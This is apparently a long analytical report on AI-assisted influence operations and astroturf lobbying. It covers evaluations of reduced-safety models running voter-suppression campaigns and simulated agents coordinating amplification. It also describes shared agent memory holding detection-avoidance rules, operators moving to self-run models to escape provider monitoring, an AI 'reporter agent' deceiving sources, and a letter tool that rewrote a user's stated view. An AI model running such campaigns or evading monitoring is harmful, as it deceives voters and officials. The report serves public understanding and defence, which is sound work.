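Campaign managers traditionally learn what works from polls, phone calls and returned coupons. The documented examples of software doing this are unimpressive, even though it should be good at it because it can track every post.

The Malaysian platform had dashboards showing the likes and views that its roughly 1,000 fake accounts generated for each target. The dashboard for one senior official showed figures in the millions, but the only evidence for them comes from the operator's own tools. Users could also set how many artificial views each target should receive, and one request was for a million views for the prime minister's account. A client could use these numbers to see how much fake activity the platform produced, but not whether any voter noticed it.

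The MEK-linked operation had a more useful system, in which members shared an agent with long-term memory files and added banned words, approved sources and rules for avoiding detection to them. The agent used these files in later sessions, so it could keep producing content without someone directing it each time, though people still decided which lessons to record.

None of these cases shows an agent checking whether real people had changed their minds and then revising its strategy on its own. Most of the content Anthropic found in 2026 drew little or no authentic engagement, and it reached the most people where state broadcasters aired it. DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether they influence public opinion remains in question.

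### Tests of agents working alone

Real operators don't publish their failures, so AI companies also test whether their models could run a campaign from start to finish. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* summarises a test that Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos Preview. The company used a version with reduced safety training and gave it tools for a simulated social network with moderators and opponents. In one scenario, the model had to run an astroturf campaign to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in another it had to inflame social divisions. Each scenario had 70 criteria for success.

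Mythos Preview met an average of 59.5 per cent of the criteria in the voting scenario and 42.1 per cent in the other. Opus 4.6, an earlier model, met 54.4 and 33.7 per cent. Anthropic concluded, and outside evaluators agreed, that Mythos Preview still needed substantial human direction for most steps. It was weak at managing a network of personas and coordinating their posts. The normal version, with safety training, refused both tasks from the start.

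In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 remained well below the level needed to run an autonomous operation in a similar test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reported that a version without safeguards scored in the range the company associates with its second-tier threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive. The test appeared to have become too easy to distinguish between strong models, and its targets were simulated people.

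In about two months, the company went from saying that its latest model clearly could not run a campaign alone to being unable to tell whether its latest model could. The influence operations it uncovered in 2026 all used weaker models than Fable or Mythos, so they are probably a poor guide to what the best agents could now do.

### Agents acting together

An astroturf campaign needs many apparent individuals, so it matters whether agents can coordinate without a person directing each one. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi et al., 2025) tested this in a simulated social network of 50 agents. Ten were operators instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 stood in for ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election. Half of these users leaned towards the campaign's politics and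 half leaned against. In each round, every agent saw some recommended posts and chose what to do.

The researchers tried three arrangements. In the simplest, the operators shared a goal but did not know who else was on their side. In another, they also knew their teammates' names. In the most organised, the operators met every five rounds to review how their posts had performed. Each proposed three ideas, and a separate agent combined them into five strategies for everyone to follow. The researchers ran each arrangement three times, for 50 rounds.

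| Average result | Shared goal only | Teammates known | Regular group decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that went to teammates' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Density of links among operators (maximum 1) | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Overlap in what operators re-shared (ordinary agents: 0.11) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Original posts with the campaign hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

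Telling the agents who their teammates were made them support each other about as much as holding meetings did. They re-shared each other's posts without being told to, and some explained that they wanted to amplify a teammate's message. Orlando and colleagues emphasise the similarity between the two arrangements. It holds for links within the group, but group decisions made a clear difference to how far the campaign spread, as the last two rows of the table show. Neither arrangement brought in more comments from ordinary agents or a more varied audience.

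The agents had an explicit goal and a hashtag, and a language model has presumably learned from many descriptions of how campaigners behave, so the study doesn't show that they invented campaigning. Orlando and colleagues ran each arrangement only three times, so they did not test the network figures for statistical significance. The simulated voters were also language models, and their adopting a hashtag after seeing it a few times is weak evidence of how real voters would behave. The study is better evidence about the operators, since agents in a real campaign would also be language models.

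*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms.

The 2025 influence-for-hire network met several of these conditions. Its personas persisted, worked towards the clients' goals on two platforms, and responded to other people's posts. It is unclear how much oversight the network needed, and no published evidence shows that it revised its tactics in response to results. No case described above clearly meets all five conditions.

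Schroeder and colleagues say that they distinguish documented trends from projections, and their verbs mostly bear this out. They treat the following as having already happened:

- Language models have produced persuasive text and shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings.
- Deepfakes and fabricated news outlets have appeared in recent election campaigns, including those of Taiwan, India and the United States in 2024.
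- The pro-Russian "Pravda" network has copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people read, which suggests that it wants AI companies' web crawlers to collect them as training data.

The more alarming claims are forecasts. A single operator could run thousands of personas. Swarms may run millions of small experiments on their messages, settle into communities for long periods and gradually change what people there believe. The paper says that whether swarms harm democracy in the ways it describes depends on how platforms, advertisers and governments behave. The forecast of thousands of personas is the closest to coming true, since the Malaysian platform already had about 1,000 accounts, though there is no evidence that they reached authentic communities.

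Cheap AI labour would let an operator post more, but the posts would not necessarily reach different people, which weakens the argument for expecting much larger effects. Schroeder and colleagues treat the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company that ran fake American accounts on Twitter in 2016, as an example of the limits of human labour, which AI can help to overcome. But one per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the company's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The Clemson network's 130,000 posts also won very little engagement.

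The two papers also differ on detection. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to escape notice by varying their language and timing. In the simulation, the operators' posts were much more alike than those of ordinary agents (about 0.9 on a similarity measure, against 0.62), and became slightly more alike as the group became better organised. The operators were all promoting one candidate, and nobody had asked them to hide, though someone running a real campaign would. Still, agents left to coordinate by themselves did not become harder to spot.

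### What a campaign costs

The total cost of a campaign is roughly:

*fixed cost + number of messages × (writing + review + identity + delivery) + expected cost of exposure*

The fixed cost covers planning and software. Identity covers whatever is needed to put a plausible name to each message. The expected cost of exposure is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the resulting loss, so a 1 per cent chance of losing $5 million counts as $50,000.

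Musser's 2023 model dealt mainly with writing and review. Musser used press reports of wages and quotas at Russian operations to estimate that a human-written social media post cost $0.06 to $1.91, averaging $0.44. Running a language model cost $0.0006 to $0.024 a post. Full automation was therefore far cheaper even then, but Musser expected most operators to want a person to approve each post.

If a human-written post costs *c*, running the model costs *m* per post, a person can review posts *α* times as fast as writing them, and a fraction *p* of the model's posts are usable, then each usable post costs (*c*/*α* + *m*)/*p*. The model saves money whenever this is less than *c*. If *c* is $0.44, *m* is $0.01, reviewing is five times as fast as writing, and half the posts are usable, each usable post costs about 20 cents, a saving of 55 per cent. Musser tried many values of *α* between 2 and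 10 and found that, on average, a model began to pay for itself once a quarter of its output was usable. A very reliable model could cut the cost of content by up to 70 per cent.

Musser also asked whether AI companies could remove this saving by detecting and banning propagandists. If there were only one model, a company that caught between 1 and 10 per cent of the posts would make human writers cheaper again. But operators can switch to models they run themselves, which no company monitors. If such a model worked 90 per cent as well as the monitored one, even ideal monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts, or 2.5 cents each. The Clemson network's move from OpenAI to Dolphin a year later fits this prediction, although nobody outside the operation knows why it switched.

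The model is partly out of date because prices have changed and some operators have evidently stopped reviewing every post. But Musser warned that maintaining fake accounts may cost more than producing the content, and that matters more now that writing is cheaper.

A campaign might want to send a state legislature 20,000 letters, each worded differently. If a person earning $20 an hour needs ten minutes for each letter, the writing takes 3,333 hours and costs about $67,000. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 400 tokens a letter, the job takes 8 million tokens, which cost $80 at an assumed price of $10 per million.

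The exact token price hardly affects the savings. *Behold Mythos!* put Claude Fable 5 at about twice the price of Anthropic's previous flagship, and at double the price the bill would be $160. At the $60 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for its best model when Musser wrote, it would have been $480. An agent that chooses its own conversations uses more tokens, because it also reads posts it doesn't reply to. If it read 5,000 tokens for every 400 it wrote, 20,000 replies would cost about $1,080, still less than 2 per cent of the human writers' wages.

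The other costs do not fall the same way. If someone reads each letter for one minute before it goes out, review costs about $6,700, more than 80 times as much as writing.

Fake identities can be cheap if they only need to pass a website's sign-up check. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports what vendors charge to get a new account through a platform's text-message verification. The average price was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan. At the US price, verifying 20,000 accounts would cost $5,200. However, when the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large provider's phone numbers worked 21 per cent of the time and another's more than 90 per cent.

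Delivery on social media also costs very little. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, an experiment for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) bought 17,442 fake comments for €121, or about 0.7 euro cents each. However, about half of the fake accounts that the researchers identified across seven platforms in the wider experiment were gone after five weeks. X had removed 82 per cent of those on its platform and TikTok only 4 per cent, so the cost of replacing accounts depends heavily on the platform.

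Deceiving a legislator's office is harder than getting past a sign-up page, because a phone number in the right country doesn't make the sender a constituent, and staff can check an address or call the sender. The broadband industry spent 49 cents a comment in 2017 and still did not get real people's consent. If a caller needs ten minutes to persuade each person to sign a letter, 20,000 signatures cost another $67,000, which cancels out all the savings from using the model.

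The table adds up the costs of mailing letters under invented names. It uses the prices above and assumes $10,000 for planning and software, $1 a letter for paper and postage, and a 1 per cent chance of a $5 million penalty like the one New Orleans imposed on Entergy.

| Cost of 20,000 letters | People write | Model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and software | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Writing | $66,700 | $80 |
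| Review | $6,700 | $6,700 |
| Identities | $5,200 | $5,200 |
| Delivery | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected cost of exposure | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | $158,600 | $91,980 |

The model cuts the cost of writing by 99.9 per cent and the total cost by 42 per cent. Identities, delivery and the risk of exposure make up 82 per cent of the remaining cost. Several of these numbers are guesses, and the risk of exposure is the most uncertain, but writing would remain a tiny part of the total under almost any plausible assumptions.

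The proportion saved by using language models would vary widely between operators and be highest for those with the least to lose. A regulated company with a reputation to protect has to care about exposure and will probably pay someone to read the letters. An anonymous operator abroad might send everything by email, skip the review and have no reason to fear a fine. With those three costs removed, the total falls from $81,900 to $15,280, a saving of 81 per cent.

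Using agents may also make a campaign either harder or easier to catch. A campaign that replaces its recruits and writers with software has far fewer people who might talk, as one of the New Orleans recruits did. But if it rents the model from a company, that company may be able to see the campaign while the operator is still building it, as Anthropic did in several of the 2026 cases.

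## AI-assisted campaigns aimed at regulators and local governments

Several campaigns aimed at American regulators and local governments in 2025 and 2026 started with the contact details of real residents and used commercial advocacy software to produce letters in their names, whereas the fake-account networks on social media mostly invented people. In most of these cases, nobody outside the software firms knows whether AI wrote the letters, though news coverage has often treated the firms' advertising of AI tools as proof that it did.

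### Gas heaters in Southern California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025 its board considered two rules to shift homes from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, the rules set targets for electric heat pumps to make up 30 per cent of heater sales by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2036. Residents could still have bought gas appliances, but manufacturers would have paid a fee of $50 to $500 on each one sold, starting at $100 for a furnace and $50 for a water heater. They would probably have passed the fee on to buyers. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths and more than 10,000 cases of asthma.

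The district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, whereas its agenda items usually attract a handful of comments. On 6 June 2025 the board voted seven to five to reject the rules and send them back to a committee.

In early 2026 the Los Angeles Times used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". GovTech reprinted the story as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick and was proud of the result. He and the company's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, had already described the campaign in August 2025 in a sponsored Campaigns and Elections interview, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*.

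Clevinger said in the interview that CiviClick had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its "database of advocates". According to Klink, the company guaranteed its results in advance and met its targets early in two rounds of outreach. It ran the second round because the district amended the rules halfway through, and district staff pointed out that people were commenting on the old version. The second round produced three times as many emails as the first, so if the total was 20,000, the first brought in about 5,000 and the second about 15,000. A total of 20,000 would be about one email for every 25 people contacted, so the total alone is not evidence of fraud.

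Klink defended the campaign as help for real residents, telling the Los Angeles Times that the district had done "a poor job of informing and educating" people about the cost of the rules, so CiviClick explained the rules and made it easy to write to the board. This is the usual argument for grassroots lobbying, and it is a good one if the residents did agree to write. But it is unclear what the outreach told them. In the interview, Klink said that one of the rules covered air conditioners and that new buildings would have had to be all-electric. The rules actually covered furnaces and water heaters, and did not ban gas. If the outreach described them as Klink did, some residents may have objected to a rule the district had not proposed.

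Klink, a partner at the lobbying firm California Strategies, did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid. The firm's clients include Sempra, the parent company of SoCalGas, a utility that opposed the rules. This connection raises the question of whether SoCalGas was involved, but no published evidence shows that either company paid for the emails.

Klink said CiviClick had made "the ultimate difference", and people inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. The board was under pressure from many other directions, though:

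- SoCalGas and its allies encouraged mayors and other officials to testify, write letters and pass resolutions against the rules. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups among the opponents.
- An industry-led campaign under the name "Cost of Living Council" had already got the proposal weakened months earlier, according to Earthjustice's *Southern California Air Regulators Reject Healthy Air Standards*. Earthjustice supported the rules and calls the Council an astroturf group.
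- Groups allied with the gas industry sued the district over its authority to make such rules, as Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California’s boldest clean-air plan in decades* reported.
- In the weeks before the vote, Bill Essayli, the Trump administration's US attorney in the region, warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court.
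- About 250 people joined the meeting in person or online, and many of them opposed the rules because of the cost.

The margin was two votes, so a single changed vote would have produced a tie. Any of these pressures, or the emails, could have been enough to change one.

### What the district's check found

The district's cybersecurity staff contacted 172 people whose names appeared on the emails. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they had no knowledge of the letters. The district correctly said that five replies were too few to draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch. They suggest that some emails were sent without the named person's knowledge, but they can't establish how many.

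Staff noticed other oddities, according to Takemura. One email thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several messages under different people's names had come from a single CiviClick address. That looks suspicious, but the platform may send all its users' mail from a shared account.

Whether and how the campaign used AI is unknown. In the 2025 interview, Clevinger boasted of "personalized 1-to-1 messages", in contrast to the standard form letters that most platforms push. Clevinger has since denied that CiviClick used AI tools in this campaign, but confirmed that it sells them to clients for personalising messages. The boast and the denial can both be true, because people can write the variations, and a simple program can shuffle prewritten sentences without AI. CiviClick's advertised features include "auto-randomizing"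 messages and unlimited subject lines, according to Futurism. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reported that the district found the emails' language patterns and metadata suspect, but did not definitively conclude that AI had written them.

Later accounts left out most of this uncertainty. The Los Angeles Times had reported that an AI-powered platform generated the messages, but that it was unclear how the campaign had used AI. KFI AM 640's *Bill Handel* (2026) ran the story under the headline "20,000 AI-Written Emails Stopped A Law". A Sierra Club press release, CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*, referred to "more than 20,000 AI-generated comments". Planning Magazine went further and mentioned AI agents in its subheading. An opinion article in the Star-Telegram stated as fact that the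 campaign had used real people's identities without their consent, and didn't mention how few people had said so.

The stronger version of the story has already influenced proposed legislation. According to Planning Magazine, the debate prompted a California bill, SB 1159, under which AI systems would not count as members of the public. However, the three people who denied sending the emails attributed to them were human, and they complained that someone had used their names.

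In February 2026, environmental and health groups asked Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate who paid for the campaign and whose identities it had used, according to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI* (2026). Twenty-two state and local officials later made a similar request. As of March 2026, nobody had opened a formal investigation, and no official findings appear to have been released since. Nastri said in March that the district was considering a "more aggressive" check of its own.

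### Emails to the Bay Area's air board

The Bay Area Air District, the equivalent agency around San Francisco, has been working on rules that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. Its board members received dozens of emails, supposedly from constituents, that called for more study of the economic effects of air rules. The emails came through Speak4, another advocacy platform that advertises AI. Speak4's client was the Common Sense Coalition, an industry association backed by the Bay Area Council, a business group whose members include Chevron.

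According to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents’ Identities*, another Sierra Club release, the emails went privately to board members. The Energy and Policy Institute, a group that monitors the fossil fuel industry, obtained 85 of them through a public records request. Reporters then contacted people whose names were on them. At least ten said they had never sent anything, including Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, whose quote became the headline of the San Francisco Chronicle's *‘This was forged’*.

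Ten out of 85 is about 12 per cent, and the true share could well be higher, since the reporters presumably did not reach everyone. This is stronger evidence of false attribution than the South Coast check, although the campaign was far smaller. The evidence of AI use is no stronger, since Takemura says only that such comments "may or may not have been AI-generated".

In spring 2026 the district's staff recommended delaying the water heater rule by a year, and the Council claimed victory. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) cites lobbying disclosures showing that Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. Chevron did not comment. The Council's spokesman, Rufus Jeffris, did not say what the money was for but sent a statement criticising "onerous mandates" and supporting consumer choice.

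The payment may well have supported the Council's wider work against the rules, but it is weak evidence that Chevron paid for the disputed emails. The emails date from 2025, and the Chronicle exposed them in March 2026, before the quarter began. Green also writes as if none of the 85 emails came from local residents, but ten denials are not enough to show that.

### A pipeline in North Carolina

A campaign in Forsyth County, North Carolina, also used CiviClick's software, a month after the South Coast vote. Williams, an Oklahoma pipeline company, wanted to add 24 miles of pipe to its Transco gas line in the area. The county can't approve or block a pipeline, but both sides wanted a resolution from its commissioners to show local opinion to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which has that power.

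From early July 2025, the seven commissioners received 1,000 to 1,500 emails supporting the project, according to one of them, Dan Besse. *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline* (Soraghan, 2025) describes the messages as nearly identical. Some arrived at three in the morning, and one came from a sender with the username "sexdemon". Besse and the board's Republican chair, Don Martin, wrote back to several constituents. The few who answered said they had not sent the emails, and Martin said some did not know what Transco was.

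The companies' explanations were inconsistent. A Williams spokesperson said that residents had visited a web page, seen a draft and sent it themselves, and that "it's possible someone might forget". But the commissioners were replying while the campaign was still going on, so senders had little time to forget. Mike Atchie, who handles community relations for Williams, told the board in August that the company had asked unnamed "groups" to contact the commissioners. Besse asked whether the senders had agreed to that particular message. Atchie answered that they opted in "on a holistic basis of energy infrastructure". He apologised and said that Williams had asked the groups to stop.

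Clevinger told Soraghan that an intermediary, which he could not name, had used the platform on Williams' behalf. "CiviClick does not run campaigns for anyone," he said. "We're a conduit." This is hard to reconcile with an interview about the South Coast campaign, published only weeks before, in which he said "we generated" the messages and called the outreach "grueling work". CiviClick may do more for some clients than for others, but it evidently isn't always just a conduit.

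The campaign seems to have hurt its client. Besse, a Democrat, had doubted that even four members of the Republican-majority board would vote against the project. On 28 August the commissioners voted unanimously to ask the federal regulator to deny the permit unless it resolved their safety and environmental concerns. Carolina Political Review's *A Fossil Fuel Company Attempted to Fake a Grassroots Movement* (2025) quotes Martin saying the emails made people wonder about "the veracity of what a company is telling you". But the resolution cites safety, the environment and electricity rates, and Besse did not claim that the emails caused the vote.

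The same article concludes that Williams paid for "an AI service to deceive local government officials". CiviClick does sell an AI service, but an ordinary template would produce near-identical emails like these, and if AI was supposed to vary the wording, it changed little.

### Neighbors for Strong Communities

The evidence of AI drafting is much stronger for two campaigns from the summer of 2026. Neighbors for Strong Communities is a nonprofit incorporated that June. Tanner Kelly, a registered California lobbyist, co-founded the nonprofit and also founded Influent, the AI company that supplies the group's letter-writing software.

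The group Neighbors campaigned in Knox County, Tennessee, for Flock Safety, which sells cameras that read licence plates. In July, Ashley Smith, a mother of four, received a text message asking her to speak up for the cameras and offering AI help with an email to officials. Smith noticed that she would get a draft only if she said she supported the cameras, so she wrote her own email opposing them, as Sledge reported in *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI* (2026). The text message revealed little about who was behind it. On its website, Neighbors described a partnership in which Flock contributed technical experience while Neighbors "independently designed and managed the resident-engagement campaign".

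Smith accused Flock of manufacturing "fake neighbors", but her account doesn't describe anyone using a false name. The group asked a real resident for a letter, and when she declined, it apparently sent nothing on her behalf.

The county commission rejected an immediate ban on the cameras in late July, according to WIVK's *Knox County Commission Votes to Continue Flock Camera Debate, Rejects Immediate Ban* (2026), but voted in August to cancel the contract. By then, commissioners had complained about how the sheriff's office bought the equipment, as WIVK's *Knox Commissioners Question Flock Camera Purchases Made Below Review Threshold* (2026) reports, and the incoming mayor had publicly supported removal. Other places were also dropping Flock, as the title of Sieber's *Knox County joins cities nationwide in removing Flock cameras* (2026) indicates. The campaign clearly failed, but the cameras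 would have been in trouble even without it.

In August the group turned to Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery, which Bonta and 11 other attorneys general had sued to block. According to Sledge's *This Mysterious “Astroturf” Group Popped Up to Defend the Paramount Merger* (2026), the group sent Californians text messages repeating reports that Paramount's chief executive, David Ellison, had threatened to move the company out of the state. The group's website then offered to help people write to Bonta.

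Rachel Antell, a documentary archivist who opposed the merger, tested the tool. The form included a prompt to describe a time when she or someone close to her had lost a job or struggled for money. Antell instead typed one sentence thanking Bonta for working to "BLOCK THE MERGER". Antell (2026) reports in *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’* that the software returned a letter with her name and postcode, urging Bonta to drop his opposition. The letter also contained a memory she had never described, of a time when "finding consistent work felt impossible".

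Kelly says the letters are "AI-assisted", not AI-generated, and help people tell real stories. The tool emailed Antell a draft and let her decide whether to send it, so no false letter went out. But someone who trusted the software and sent the draft without reading it carefully would have given a state official invented testimony. *Before Astroturfing for Paramount, Did This Firm Flack for Flock?* (Antell, 2026) reports that Kelly later conceded Antell had found "something that should not have happened" and said the group had strengthened its safeguards. The form had closed by then. This was one test by an opponent of the merger, and it doesn't show how often the tool reversed people's views. Kelly said that thousands of real Californians had taken part.

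Techdirt's *Fake Consumer Group Using AI To Generate Fake Support For Paramount Merger* reports that the group says Paramount does not "directly" fund it but won't name its donors. Warner Bros. Discovery denied paying for the texts, and Paramount had not commented when Antell wrote.

Bonta settled with Paramount in September (Common Dreams, *'Massive Betrayal'*, 2026), but nothing suggests that the letters were the reason. Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass had publicly urged a settlement (Manfredi, *Karen Bass Urges Paramount, State AGs to 'Find Common Ground'*, 2026), and Ellison's threat to leave was a much bigger problem for a California politician than the letters. Even Free Press, which opposed the merger, blamed pressure from billionaires and Gavin Newsom (*Attorney General Bonta Caves to Pressure from Billionaires and Gavin Newsom*).

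### Grading the five campaigns

There is no evidence that AI agents carried out any of these campaigns. The two Neighbors campaigns count as AI-assisted because Influent's software wrote drafts by itself, but a resident had to send each one. The campaigns differ more on the other three questions.

| Campaign | Was the sponsor hidden? | Were identities false or used without consent? | Did a machine write the text? |
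|---|---|---|---|
| South Coast | Yes; the funders are still unknown | Three people denied their emails; the extent is unknown | Unknown; CiviClick denies using AI |
| Bay Area | Yes, until the press exposed it | Yes, for at least ten of 85 emails | Unknown |
| Forsyth County | Apparently, until commissioners objected | Yes, by several senders' accounts; the number is unknown | Unknown; the wording suggests a template |
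| Knox County | Partly; the website named Flock, but the text message revealed little | No evidence | AI drafts were on offer; how many people sent one is unknown |
| Paramount merger | Yes; the group won't name its donors | No evidence | Yes, in the one draft made public |

None of the five campaigns has both evidence of misused names and firm evidence of AI use, though there is evidence of each in separate campaigns. Describing them together can easily give the impression that AI is being used to forge letters from residents on a large scale, which none of the cases demonstrates by itself.

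### How the platforms differ from form letters

A traditional form letter goes out to an organisation's own members, and the identical copies reveal the organiser. Newer platforms offer to find people for clients that have no members, as CiviClick did with its database in Southern California. They also offer to word each letter differently, so that officials are less likely to notice the organiser. According to Carolina Political Review, CiviClick claims that legislative staff are 86 per cent less likely to flag messages written by its AI generator as form emails.

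Both kinds of campaign support only one side. People expect that from a union, and a member who disagrees can ignore the email. But a form letter is obviously the organisation's text. The Neighbors form asked people about their own lives, which implied that the letter would reflect their views, and in Antell's case it produced the client's conclusion anyway. The software in effect replaces the writers whom Davies Communications kept standing by for its telephone recruits.

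So far, only the Neighbors campaigns clearly combine all of these features. The emails in Forsyth County looked so much alike that officials spotted the organiser at once, and nobody has shown that AI varied the wording in Southern California.

The firms' defence depends more on whether people consented than on whether AI was used. A person can agree to hear from a group, to support a cause in general, or to send a particular letter, and only the last makes the letter theirs. A member who signs and posts a form letter has agreed to send it. Atchie's "holistic" opt-in sounds more like general support. A vendor that guarantees its numbers before contacting anyone has a reason to be lax about consent, much like the lead generators that invented it in the 2017 net neutrality campaign.

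The platforms could answer the accusation with records of who approved which text and when. Williams suggested that CiviClick could provide contact details for the sender of every message in Forsyth County. Clevinger did not respond when Soraghan asked him about that.

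## Campaigns to influence AI policy

AI is the subject of influence campaigns as well as a tool for them. In 2026, AI executives, investors and companies spent heavily on US elections to try to get the laws they wanted. Most of that spending was open, but several covert campaigns also tried to shape the debate over AI laws. A few relied on AI. Others paid influencers or recruited respectable allies, much as campaigns did before language models.

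### The money in the open

The biggest spender is Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes regulations it thinks would constrain AI innovation. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections but must name their donors. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports, based on election filings, that Leading the Future's network had received $125 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. In April, Leading the Future put the total for all its affiliated groups at more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, is a 501(c)(4), so it usually doesn't have to name its donors.

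Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safety rules, directly opposes Leading the Future. It is also a 501(c)(4). Anthropic, the source of much of the evidence on AI-run campaigns, has given it $40 million and so has taken a side in the dispute over AI laws.

Both networks fund separate super PACs for each party's voters. Leading the Future gave $20 million to Think Big, which praised a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", and another $20 million to American Mission, which called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First Action's super PACs also supported candidates from both parties. None of the ads that Koltai describes mentioned AI, so voters could hardly have guessed what the donors wanted. But the ads were not astroturfing, because they ran under the super PACs' own names and did not pretend to come from ordinary citizens.

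The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state bill to regulate AI. Bores lost in June. Sledge tracked the spending for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises the figures.

The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission alleging that Think Big and American Mission hide whom they pay. *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports the allegation that more than 90 per cent of their spending went through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence. Outsiders also may not be able to find out who funds Public First Action and Build American AI.

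OpenAI denies directing or funding Leading the Future, and says the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity. The newsletter Obsolete, whose author is strongly critical of both organisations, lists reasons why many people in Washington don't believe this. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, helped set up the super PAC, though he says he is not involved in running it. In June Nathan Leamer, the director of Build American AI, referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a reporter, and OpenAI again denied it. There is good evidence that OpenAI executives helped create and fund the group, but much less that the company itself paid anything, a distinction some critics ignore when they call it "OpenAI's super PAC".

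### A news site with no reporters

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, received an email from "Michael Chen", a reporter at a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Chen wanted a comment for a story about an AI bill in Tennessee. The email gave the story's full headline and offered only a written interview. Calvin sent it to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog that investigates AI companies. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston concluded that Chen almost certainly did not exist and that the site had no human reporters.

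PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, was also a target. Chen had contacted the group in February about a story on "escalating anti-AI radicalism", according to PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*.

The site launched on 29 December 2025 and had published 94 articles in less than four months, with no bylines and no named editors. Johnston ran them through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which flagged 69 per cent as fully AI-written and 28 per cent as partly AI-written, and classed three as human-written.

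The site's own code is better evidence than detectors, which make mistakes. Every visitor's browser downloaded a file that included the private editing screen. The screen had a button labelled "Generate Story Draft", a box for background information for the AI, and another for questions for the "AI interviewer" to ask. A public data feed also recorded each article's progress through an automated review. Someone typically worked through the flagged problems in 44 seconds and published the article ten seconds later. In 42 of the 94 cases, the operators published an article that the software had rated overall as needing revision. These times exclude any earlier reading. Still, human review, which Musser expected to remain a large part of the cost of AI propaganda, seems to have shrunk to about a minute per article.

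The code also refers to a "reporter agent" that uploads finished interviews. Johnston infers that an AI agent wrote to sources under Chen's name and collected their answers. This is reasonable, although a person could have pasted machine-written text into the email to Calvin. At least one expert, Harvard Business School professor Joseph Fuller, took part in good faith and wrote on LinkedIn that he was pleased to share his thoughts with "a number of independent journalists". Many of the site's other quotations came from pages already on the web.

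Acutus published an article about John Sherman, an AI safety advocate who had suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI. The article named the clients of Sherman's video production firm and reported that Acutus had contacted each of them to ask whether they would keep working with him. Contacting them could have done real damage to his business even if nobody read the article.

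The evidence about who ran the site is circumstantial. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to it, and Patrick Hynes, the president of a Republican public relations firm called Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. Acutus had also quoted Hynes as a source, and several of its stories suited Novus's clients, such as the drug industry's trade association. Novus's client list also included Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose chief executive co-founded the super PAC Leading the Future. The case against Novus is fairly strong, but the connection to the super PAC depends on that one line in the client list and on the similarity between the site's AI coverage and the super PAC's arguments. Only 14 of the articles, about 15 per cent, were about AI, which suggests that a public relations firm used the site for many clients.

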